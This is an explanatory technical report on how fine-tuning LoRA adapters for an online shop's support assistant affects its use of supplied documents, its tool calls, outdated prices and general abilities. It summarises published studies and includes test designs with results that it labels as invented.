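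As explained earlier, training can't change which records the software lets the model access. But it can change whether the model asks for data, whether its request is valid, whether it reads the result, and whether it trusts the result more than its memory. (Whether it then reveals the data to the wrong person is the privacy problem described earlier.)

The shop's tickets could easily damage the first of these steps. The human agents looked up orders on another screen, so a typical ticket contains a customer's question and the reply "Your parcel left on Tuesday", but no record of the lookup. Each such ticket trains the model to state a date without looking it up, and since the model has no other source for it, it learns to write a plausible one.

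### Finding one sentence in a long text

Most research concerns documents already in the context. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. In the paper's example, the hidden sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The score, called recall, is the share of the sentence's keywords that appear in the first 100 tokens of the answer. Each model was tested 400 times, using 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the hidden sentence.

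Researchers compared eight pretrained open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters with the same developers' instruction-tuned versions. Instruction-tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. With the template, six of the eight recalled less than their pretrained versions. The worst fell from 100% to 84.7%, and the other five lost between 0.4 and 7.4 percentage points. These tests supplied the first words of the answer. Without those words, the worst model's recall fell to 72%.

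Without the chat template, the worst model scored 99.3%, and all eight instruction-tuned models did better than with it. They could therefore still find the sentence, but did so less reliably when markers labelled the text as a user's message. The shop can't solve the problem by removing the template, because the assistant needs it to tell the customer's messages from its own.

Wang and colleagues then chose, from a middle layer, the attention head that attended most to the user's text, and measured its attention as the model produced the first word of its answer. Adding the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the assistant's own text in every model they examined. Some of these models made no mistakes at these lengths, so the shift doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

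To test whether the shift causes the errors, the researchers multiplied the attention to everything except the user's text by a factor α below one, then rescaled the total to one. If 60% of the attention goes to the user's text and α is 0.5, the new share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 75%. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, this raised recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. It closed less than half of the gap, even though the researchers picked the α that worked best on this same test. On DROP, where the model has to calculate with facts from a passage, the score fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.8. The shift in attention seems to explain some of the errors, but the researchers doubt that it explains all of them.

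### Why instruction tuning can weaken reading

In many training conversations, the model can answer correctly without reading much of what the user supplied. Wang and colleagues estimated how often answers depend on the user's text by measuring the share of attention each answer gave to it, using the attention head with the highest share. With a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, counted as dependent on context, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, two other common training sets. These percentages depend on the threshold and on the small model used for the measurement, but at any reasonable setting, most of the data gives the model little practice in reading what the user supplied.

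In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested models over the course of instruction tuning on contexts that contradicted their parametric knowledge (what they can state from their weights alone). The models' reliance on the context rose at first and then fell. Goyal and colleagues report that the fall starts quite early, while scores on standard benchmarks are still rising. A developer who keeps the version with the best benchmark score may therefore keep one that relies less on documents than an earlier version did.

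They attribute the fall to training examples whose context repeats something the model already knows. A calculation with the shop's tickets shows how such examples can come to dominate training. Suppose a quarter of the tickets can be answered only from an attached order record, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 on these and 0.8 on the rest. Training pushes the right answer up in proportion to one minus its probability. The tickets that need the record contribute 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24 to this push and the rest contribute 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so at first most of the training teaches the model to read the record.

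Later in training, the probabilities have risen to 0.95 for the tickets that need the record and 0.9 for the rest. The first group now contributes 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and the second contributes 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, six times as much. The model can improve on the second group equally well by strengthening its memory or by reading the record. Memory and the record never disagree in the training data, so the model can't learn from these tickets which to trust when they do.

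Whether a training example teaches a model to use a supplied document therefore depends on the model as well as the text. If a support ticket about descaling a kettle comes with a page from the manual, a large model can probably answer without the page, but a small model might need it.

### When less reliance on context is reasonable

A model is sometimes right to ignore its context. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tested how pretrained and instruction-tuned models from three families responded to false statements in the context. The instruction-tuned models followed short, bare claims much less often than the pretrained ones did, but when a coherent passage supported the same claim, both kinds followed it in 88 to 100% of cases. Instruction tuning had apparently made the models less likely to accept unsupported claims, which is useful when strangers make such claims in a chat. Some of the change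 was abstention. The instruction-tuned Gemma model gave neither the false answer nor the remembered one on 48 prompts, while the pretrained version never did this.

This scepticism might still affect the shop, because an order record is only a line of JSON with a status and a date, with no supporting evidence. If the model treats the record like an unsupported claim from an unknown source, it may give the usual delivery time instead. *Rewired or Gated?* tested models with false statements about facts they knew, so it is uncertain whether the result carries over to records from a trusted database.

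Models handle contradictions from real documents better than those from invented ones. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) first asked models questions without any document and kept only the questions where the model's wrong answer conflicted with the real source text. They then asked again with the text. Llama2-7B repeated its old wrong answer in only 0.4 to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, in 0.1 to 6.2%. Both models still gave a new wrong answer to about a fifth of the questions on average. An evaluation that checked only for remembered answers would miss most of these errors.

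Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to repeat its wrong answer when that answer appears in the document. Order records often contain an old and a new value, such as the original and revised delivery dates. The researchers tested the models without extra fine-tuning, so the figures show how a base model might behave before the shop trains its adapter.

### Marking the examples that need their context

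Wang and colleagues tried to preserve the model's use of the user's text by labelling the training examples. They added a special indicator token to every instruction that scored above their threshold and fine-tuned as usual, so that the model could associate the token with answers that depend on that text. After training, the operator adds the token to any request that depends on a document.

They applied this to three pretrained models, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using each of the three training sets. For the two larger models they used QLoRA, which is LoRA with the frozen weights stored at lower precision. The table compares these two models trained with and without the indicator.

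| Model and training data | Needle recall | SQuAD | General chat score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ShareGPT | 33.8%, 70.1% | 76.8, 79.1 | 6.49, 5.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraChat | 98.5%, 97.3% | 83.8, 85.8 | 5.71, 5.81 |
| Llama-2-7B, WizardLM | 73.8%, 92.5% | 82.9, 83.1 | 5.78, 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B, ShareGPT | 89.6%, 94.0% | 83.1, 84.8 | 7.44, 7.16 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraChat | 100%, 100% | 85.1, 86.3 | 7.24, 6.85 |
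| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 98.5%, 98.7% | 88.3, 88.5 | 7.11, 7.53 |

SQuAD consists of questions about short passages, scored by the percentage of replies that contain the right answer. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and data, including those with TinyLlama, but never by more than three points. Results on the needle test improved a lot where ordinary training had gone badly and hardly changed elsewhere. General chat scores fell in three of the nine combinations. The researchers added the token to every test request, even those with no document to read, which may have caused some of those falls.

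They also warn that the model could learn other features of the marked examples along with the habit of reading. For instance, marked examples were often longer. Training with the same number of tokens placed at random would have shown how much the choice of examples mattered.

The idea is more useful to the shop than the attention score. The shop knows which tickets depend on an order record, so it can label those itself. Its software can add the same label automatically whenever it adds a record to the context.

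### When training makes models rely more on documents

Some fine-tuning makes a model's answers less faithful to the texts it is given. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied texts. They then trained it on general instructions, using only examples without a text to read. In the second stage, its score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness, a measure of how well the text supports the answer, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks where it had to write its own sentences about a text.

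The answers had also become longer, and longer answers can contain more unsupported statements. But faithfulness fell substantially even among answers that were no longer than the reference answers. Similarity to the reference answers barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.32. The model still gave much of the right content, but apparently added claims that weren't in the text. A test that only checks for the right answer would miss these added claims.

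Wu and colleagues also tested the reverse by training Vicuna-7B, a chat model, to answer questions about supplied texts and summarise them. The model became more faithful to supplied texts, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Part of the drop came from the model adapting to the format of the training answers, which were often only a few words long. In a separate check on Alpaca instructions, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% among answers that had stayed roughly the same length.

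Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, compared models trained on examples with supporting texts to models trained on examples without them. The models trained with texts attended more to the supplied information and relied less on their parametric knowledge, but did worse on knowledge questions when no text was available. Training can therefore shift a model towards relying on documents or on memory, and either shift has drawbacks.

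The most direct evidence about adapters comes from *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2024). They trained five chat models, Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tuned the learning rate for every model, so the comparison avoids the flaw that undermined some of the forgetting studies. One of the five question sets was about Amazon products, with much of the information in JSON.

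When every training question came with a correct document, the models became much better at extracting answers on the harder sets. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. On the Amazon questions, the trained open models overtook GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had received only instructions.

Shen and colleagues found that the same training made models less able to ignore a document that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer, and to answer from memory instead. This ability declined mainly on the two easier question sets, general knowledge and school science, because the models had little knowledge to fall back on in the others. It often declined less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to LoRA's smaller number of trainable parameters, but they didn't test that explanation by varying the rank.

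Changing the training data repaired most of the damage. When half of the training questions came with a misleading document, the models answered questions with such documents almost as well as they did without any document, on three of the five sets. They still extracted answers from correct documents just as well, although they had seen only half as many correct documents in training. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results.

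Training on contradictions has a stronger effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents a method that finds passages in conflict with a model's memory and adds a training loss term that penalizes low attention to them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave exactly the right answer to 49.0% of single-step questions in ConFiQA, a test with deliberately altered facts, and the full method raised this to 91.7%. Training data also came from ConFiQA, and the method filters the passages first, so the gain can't be attributed to the attention term alone. On SQuAD, the gain was smaller, from 46.0% to 53.3%.

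The effect of such training also depends on the base model. Another method in the same comparison trained models to prefer answers that follow the passage. It raised Llama's score on the ConFiQA questions from 49.0% to 76.7% but left Qwen3-8B's at about 64%.

These results are consistent if we account for the training data. Wang, Bai and colleagues studied examples that the model could often answer from memory, as did Goyal and colleagues. Shen and colleagues used documents that always held the answer, and their models learned to rely on documents too much. Fine-tuning on the shop's tickets would likewise teach a model how much to rely on documents.

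| Ticket in the training data | How the model can get it right | What it is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is only in an attached record | By reading the record | To rely on records |
| The answer is in the record and in memory | Either way | Possibly to rely on memory |
| The reply uses a record that the ticket doesn't include | By memorising or guessing | To answer without looking anything up |
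| The attached record belongs to another order | By noticing the mismatch | To check a record before using it |

Shen and colleagues wanted their models to answer from memory when a document didn't help. That suits a science quiz, but an assistant should never answer from memory about a customer's order. The correct reply to a ticket in the last row is therefore that the assistant couldn't find the order.

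### Training on tools

With tools, the model also has to choose whether to make a call, a step that the studies of documents leave out. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan tool calls without a list of tools in the prompt. The models worked on industrial maintenance tasks, with 23 tools on five servers. The list took up about 2,200 of the 2,400 tokens in an ordinary prompt, and leaving it out cut the input by nearly 95%.

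One study used QLoRA at rank 32 to train Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B on about 1,700 examples, then compared the models' plans with reference plans for 30 new requests. The original Gemma's F1 score for choosing the right tools was 0.47 with the full tool list in its prompt and zero without it. Without the list, the trained Gemma scored 0.64 and the trained Qwen 0.61. The adapters had clearly learned which tools exist and when to use them.

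The models paid for this on 100 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, rank 8 | 84% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, rank 32 | 84% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B, rank 32 | 75% | 46% |

At rank 32, Gemma got 21 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. The paired calculation described earlier gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 26 points for the loss, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The true loss may be slightly larger than 17 points, since the original model scored 87% when the researchers ran it at reduced precision.

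Some of the finer conclusions have much weaker support. Shemla and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher rank improves planning but reduces general ability, but the two ranks differ by only two questions out of 100, and each was trained only once. They also call Qwen's drop in logical reasoning, from 75% to 25%, especially severe, but that part of the test had only eight questions. Qwen's overall loss of 29 points is large enough to take seriously. Qwen's adapter had 1.62% as many parameters as the model itself, compared with 0.63% for Gemma's. This might explain why Qwen lost more, though the two models differ in many other ways.

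Training on a wide variety of tools can do similar harm. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *LoKI*, tested ToolACE, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that its developers had trained with LoRA on a dataset covering 26,507 tools. Over six general tests, it scored on average 16% lower than the original model, in relative terms. Most of the loss came from two tests of common sense. On one, WinoGrande, the score fell from 63.0% to 42.8%. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score well below that suggests that many replies weren't in a form the test could mark. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the model lost only about one point. It therefore probably kept more of its abilities than the average suggests.

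### Missing and needless calls

Both studies trained models on tool use itself, so they can't show whether an adapter trained for something else, such as formatting support replies, makes a model call its tools less often or call them for no reason. Shemla and colleagues scored argument names and overall plan quality as well as the choice of tools, but all of their requests needed tools, so the scores don't show whether a model also calls tools when it doesn't need them.

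Wang, Ping and colleagues report a measure of needless calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, based on requests that none of the available tools can handle. ToolACE scored 88.1%, and the versions trained with their own method scored between 82.2% and 87.7%. They treat lower scores as better and suggest that their method reduces hallucination. But the leaderboard appears to count the cases in which a model correctly makes no call, which would make lower scores worse. The comparison also has no score for the original Llama model, so it doesn't show whether training on tools increased needless calls.

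Which error to expect probably also depends on the training data. If the shop's training tickets never include a database lookup, the adapter may make the assistant stop using the database, but if every ticket includes one, the assistant may query the database even when a customer only writes to say thank you. Format specialisation could also cause missing calls. Tool requests are often in JSON, as are the replies the assistant was trained to give, so it might start a reply where it should have written a tool request.

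If an adapter has memorized a list of tools and the shop then renames its lookup tool, the model may keep using the old name, even when the prompt describes the new one. The software would reject the call, so the customer's data would be safe, but she wouldn't get an answer. Shemla and colleagues propose testing trained models both with and without the list in the prompt. To detect this error, the list should also differ from the one used in training.

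### A planted-record test for the support assistant

The shop can test all of these steps at once by adding invented customers to a copy of the order database, with records that contradict the answers the model would give without the database.

1. The developers ask both the base model and the fine-tuned model each question with the database switched off, and note any answers. For example, the fine-tuned model may say that a kettle cost £30, the price in the old tickets.
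2. They plant an order record with a different answer, such as £37. They also include a detail that nobody could guess, such as an unusual courier name.
3. They switch the database on and ask for both the price and the courier, with the adapter on and with it off.
4. They take the tool calls from the software's log and check each reply against the record.

The courier name shows whether the model used the record. If a reply contains the right courier but the old price, the model took the courier from the record but the price from memory. If both are wrong, it probably didn't use the record at all. The test should use the same chat template as the live assistant, since Wang, Bai and colleagues' models did better without a chat template.

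Here are some invented results for 200 questions.

| Result | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Called the database | 190 | 130 |
| Made a valid call for the right order | 184 | 122 |
| Read the record (gave the right courier) | 182 | 118 |
| Gave the price in the record | 178 | 98 |

The share of correct prices falls from 89% to 49%, mostly because of missing calls. If the fine-tuned model made as many calls as the base model and stayed as accurate after each call as it is now, it would get about 143 prices right, or 72%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the 20 replies in which the model read the record but gave a different price. The developers should check which price it gave. If it is the price from the old tickets, the adapter has stored outdated facts, which the next section covers. If it is some other number, the model has misread the record, as Kortukov and colleagues'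 models often did.

To tell whether the adapter fails to call the tool or misreads the record, the shop can rerun the questions with the record already in the context. If the adapter then does as well as the base model, the only problem is that it doesn't call the tool. The shop could fix that without retraining by having its software fetch the record whenever a customer's message contains an order number.

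A few more cases would cover the other errors:

- Messages that need no lookup, such as thanks or a question about opening hours, to count needless calls.
- Records that contain both an old and a new value, because these make it easier for a model to repeat a remembered answer.
- Lookups that return an error or another customer's order, where the assistant should admit that it couldn't find the information.
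- A renamed tool, with the new name in the prompt.
- An order that the assistant has no permission to see, which the software should refuse whether the adapter is on or off.

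## Does an adapter update outdated knowledge or preserve it?

An adapter may teach only a format and leave the base model's knowledge alone, bring in old facts with its training answers, or teach new facts on purpose. If the shop's assistant quotes £30 for a kettle that now costs £37, it probably learned the old price from the tickets it was trained on. The base model can be out of date too, because its knowledge ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. An adapter can also keep a product on an old base model, because an adapter fits only the model its developers trained it for.

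### A new format over old knowledge

Training a model on a format doesn't have to damage what it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used full fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer short factual questions. When the training set contained only facts the model already knew, it learned the format within one or two passes over the data. After training, it still correctly answered about 96% of questions on a separate set of known facts. But such training adds no new facts, so it doesn't move the model's knowledge cutoff.

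The new format can make the cutoff harder to notice. A chat model's replies often include a warning that it can't find something or that its information may be old. The shop's JSON has no field for such a warning, and the human agents who wrote the old replies had no reason to include one.

Even a little training can stop a model from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 LoRA adapters on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of 21,036 factual questions. After training on just 11 questions, ten of which it could already answer reliably, it declined none. The training used a high learning rate and ten passes over the data, so a lower rate or fewer passes might preserve some of these refusals.

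A model's answers can also be older than its cutoff. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, collected 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019. The researchers suspect that the training data contained less text about recent facts. A format adapter would not correct this lag.

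### Old prices in the support tickets

The shop's tickets teach the adapter old prices as well as the JSON format. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted secret numbers in some of the answers for a training task to measure how much of this incidental detail an adapter keeps. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones.

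The same adapter stored none of the secrets when trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for good answers among its own attempts. The model rarely or never guessed a secret, so it never got a reward for one. Supervised training on tickets, by contrast, gives the model the old price directly, and a popular kettle's price may appear in dozens of tickets.

A small adapter has room for thousands of prices. When Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to memorise random tokens, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a model with 2.2 million parameters. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter. A price in whole pounds below £1,000 takes about 10 bits. A rank-16 adapter on a single 4096 by 4096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could hold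 about 26,000 prices.

These figures come from long runs meant to fill the adapter, so ordinary training would store less. The amount stored also depends on where the adapter is placed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA stored 2.27 bits per parameter in the feed-forward matrices but at most 0.53 in the attention matrices. Prompt tuning stored only 0.19 bits per parameter on the tiny model, though that figure comes from a single run.

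Old training data can affect more than the facts it contains. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, without trying to teach it a date, and its answers to the researchers' own questions shifted towards 2017. They suspect that the dataset's creators used information from around that time. If the shop trains a recent base model on tickets from several years ago, the assistant might therefore give older answers about customs rules or couriers than the base model would.

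### Training on new facts

The developers could instead put current prices in the training data, but the model might then start to hallucinate about other facts, meaning that it presents false statements as true.

The best-known early study is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on question-and-answer pairs, apparently updating all its weights. Before training, they asked the model each question many times, using ten different sets of solved examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set.

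The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on separate test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of the unknown examples lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

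The loss was much larger for some facts. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly recalled 95.6% of the facts it had known best if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned a general tendency to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support.

More recent experiments suggest a different cause. Kaplan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned new ones. They then taught models facts about invented places. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had code-like names such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

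A general habit of guessing or a lack of storage space should have caused errors with both kinds of names. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations, much as overlapping inputs did in the rank-one example.

LoRA didn't solve the problem. Kaplan and colleagues tried it at several ranks, along with other ways of limiting changes to the weights, and accuracy on the known facts still ended between 78% and 84%. With self-distillation, it ended at 91%. This method saves a copy of the model once it has learned the format, then penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and the copy's during later training. The model still learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary training.

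Training on ordinary instructions caused smaller losses. Full fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered the same model's accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points. Training on the shop's tickets might cause a loss between these results, because the tickets contain many unfamiliar prices but also a lot of ordinary conversation.

### How many facts can an adapter hold?

Pletenev and colleagues taught their rank-1 adapters between 1 and 3,000 new facts. The adapters learned nearly all of them, including 98% of the largest set, but the model lost other facts. Before training, it answered 2,732 of the test questions correctly every time. The table shows how many of these it got wrong in all ten attempts after training, each with different solved examples.

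| Training data | Known facts lost |
|---|---|
| 1 new fact | 5 |
| 10 new facts | 409 |
| 50 new facts | 392 |
| 100 new facts | 314 |
| 500 new facts and 500 known facts | 802 |

The losses don't rise steadily with the number of new facts, so the table doesn't show how many are safe to add. With ten new facts, the model often fell back on a few answers. In one such case, it named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers. The earlier paper *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Ten facts fit into one training batch, so every update pushed the model towards the same ten answers. A larger set has more variety, which may be why 100 facts did less damage than ten.

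The adapter can't have run out of capacity. It had about 1.8 million trained parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could store more than 1,000 bits for each of 3,000 facts, far more than the name of a town requires. Capacity measurements show how much an adapter can memorise, but not how much it can learn before its other answers get worse.

Mixing in ten known facts for each of the 3,000 new ones reduced the share of answers that became less reliable from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the same ten passes. Most of these results come from one model at one learning rate, though a brief check on Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a similar decline.

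### Facts that appear in one wording but not another

A model may fail to use a new fact that was in its training data. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that OLMo2-7B often named an earlier US president although its fine-tuning data contained the current one. In *SearchInstruct* (2025), researchers updated Gemma 3 27B with recent facts. The updated model could sometimes answer a specific question, such as who is president of Iran, but had little other knowledge of the subject.

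Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these two problems. They mostly used Pythia-410M, a small model without instruction training, and facts about invented countries and their invented capitals. They first trained one version of the model on a set of facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and lines such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both identically on new facts, all written as statements.

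Both versions completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly for the new facts. When the prompt was the list item "- Capital of X:", the version trained only on statements got 0.0% right and the other got 97.7%. Neither had seen that exact form before. The difference must come from the earlier training, because both were trained on the new facts in the same way.

Both versions of the model had the fact in their weights. Jang and colleagues took the vector that the statement-only model produces just before the answer to "The capital of X is" and inserted it while the model processed the failing prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The end of the prompt mattered most, and changing the colon to "is" recovered most of the answers.

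They found the same contrast with LoRA and in other models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It was weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which got about 60% of the list prompts right without help. A large chat model trained on many kinds of requests may have even less trouble, and the researchers acknowledge that instruction training could change the effect.

Checking a price in one wording is therefore not enough for the shop. An assistant that learned the new price from sentences like "The kettle costs £37" may not produce 37 in a JSON "price" field. It could still give the old price there, even while giving the new one in ordinary sentences.

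### Shifting the year of the answers

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more current without adding knowledge when the base model has already seen a newer fact but tends to give an older one. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, apparently updating all its weights, on the 2022 answers to 5,000 questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly. On other questions, the model's F1 score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Training on answers from random years didn't generally make the model more current, so the gain didn't come from learning the format alone.

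The researchers could also train the model to give answers from 2010, which suggests that it had stored several versions of many facts and that training changed which one it gave. But a prompt that stated the year and included a few recent examples scored 27.4, almost as high as fine-tuning. Models newer than Llama 2 may need less help. Neither method can supply a fact that changed after the cutoff, so the shop would still need a current document, training on the new fact or a newer base model.

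### When the base model changes

Moving to a newer base model usually means training a new adapter. The old adapter won't load if the new model's matrices have different sizes. If the sizes match, it may load, but the directions it responds to can have a different meaning in the new model.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page describes this dependence for the language model built into Apple's devices. Apple tells developers to train a separate LoRA adapter for each version of its training toolkit, because each version matches a particular range of operating systems. The page lists toolkit 26.0.0 as the last release and as incompatible with version 27 and later of Apple's systems. In the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a reply apparently from Apple staff says Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27.

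An app developer who relied on a custom adapter therefore cannot carry it forward by retraining. Apple had already advised developers to try better prompts and tool calling before training an adapter, and it recommends tool calling for access to outside knowledge.

Because the shop uses an open model, it can keep the old base model and adapter running for years, and may want to if retraining and testing are expensive. The assistant's general knowledge would then stay at the old cutoff. If the shop does upgrade but trains the new adapter on the same old tickets, it will probably add last year's prices to a model that was never trained on them.

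### A dated-question test

To find out where an outdated answer comes from, the shop can ask about facts whose dates of change it knows. The test needs three kinds of question:

- Public facts that changed well before the base model's cutoff, such as a customs rule, where the model could know the current answer.
- Public facts that changed after the cutoff, which the model can only get from a document.
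- The shop's own facts that changed after its staff wrote the tickets, such as the kettle's price.

The developers ask every question with the adapter on and off, and with and without a current document. For each question, they record the current answer, all earlier answers, and the date of each change. An answer counts as current if it matches the current fact, outdated if it matches an earlier one, and invented if it matches neither. A reply of "I don't know" counts as an abstention. A person should classify vague replies.

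Outdated and invented answers need to be distinguished because they have different causes. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) classified 3,511 answers from each of six open models. In every model, more answers were classed as invented (confabulations) than as outdated, by about 2 to 1 in Gemma-2-9B and 12 to 1 in Qwen-2.5-7B. A test that labelled every wrong answer as outdated would greatly overstate how many errors came from old knowledge.

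The results below are invented. Each row covers 100 questions, and each cell shows the number for the base model, then the number with the adapter.

| Question and document | Current | Outdated | Invented | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed before cutoff, no document | 62, 60 | 20, 24 | 8, 14 | 10, 2 |
| Changed after cutoff, no document | 0, 0 | 45, 79 | 9, 19 | 46, 2 |
| Changed after cutoff, current document | 96, 95 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
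| Shop price, no document | 0, 0 | 0, 71 | 8, 27 | 92, 2 |
| Shop price, current price list | 97, 78 | 0, 19 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |

The adapter has hardly changed the assistant's knowledge of public facts, but it has almost stopped the assistant from abstaining on them. It has also added old prices that the base model never had. In 19 cases, the assistant gives the old price even with the current price list in its context. Supplying documents would fix nearly all the errors about public facts, but to fix the rest, the shop would have to remove the old prices from the training data and retrain.

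The published cutoff may be wrong, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that finding the real one is not straightforward. If a model given no documents often knows the current answer to questions about changes after that date, its training data probably extends further than the shop thought. The developers should therefore leave a gap of several months on either side of the stated date. They should also ask about prices in both ordinary sentences and JSON, since a fact may appear in only one of them.

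An old document can cause the same error as old weights. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) showed that an outdated medical document can make a model give an outdated recommendation even when it answers correctly without any document. To test for this, the shop can add a condition in which the model receives last year's price list, clearly dated, alongside the current one. If the base model also quotes the old list, the shop needs to fix its document search, because retraining the adapter wouldn't help.

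## Which training choices and safeguards reduce side effects?

Developers can train an adapter more gently, correct its weights afterwards, limit when it runs, or check its output with ordinary software. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on refusals and general knowledge, so there is much less evidence about privacy, policy text and tool calls.

### Learning rate and the choice of version

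The simplest remedy is a smaller learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities and kept performance in the target domain comparable. Some general ability was still lost in certain cases, so they also tried other methods, including LoRA, averaging the weights of several models, and their own method, which weights the tokens of each example differently in the training loss. Their method gave the best balance between general abilities and target-domain performance, but none of the methods removed the trade-off completely.

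In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by supervised fine-tuning, probably of all its weights. A version trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points less on tool use than the best version, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities. With smaller batches, the model takes more steps in each pass through the data, so it can still learn the task when each step is small.

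A developer who kept the version with the highest target score would have chosen the one that forgot more. Joshi and colleagues instead propose setting a limit on how much the other abilities may decline, then choosing the version within that limit that gains the most on the target task. They measure the decline as an average over nine categories, including refusals, so a 27-point fall in refusals alone would lower the average by only 3 points. The shop should therefore set a separate limit for each behaviour it cares about. It should also use different prompts for choosing a version and for the final test, because the best score among 20 versions is usually partly due to luck.

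A lower learning rate and smaller batches in a second round of training also help preserve what the model learned in the first. When the researchers trained a model on science questions and then on tool use, a second round with a higher learning rate and larger batches gave good results on tool use but erased much of the progress in science. With the lower settings, the model learned both.

### Rank, layers and number of passes

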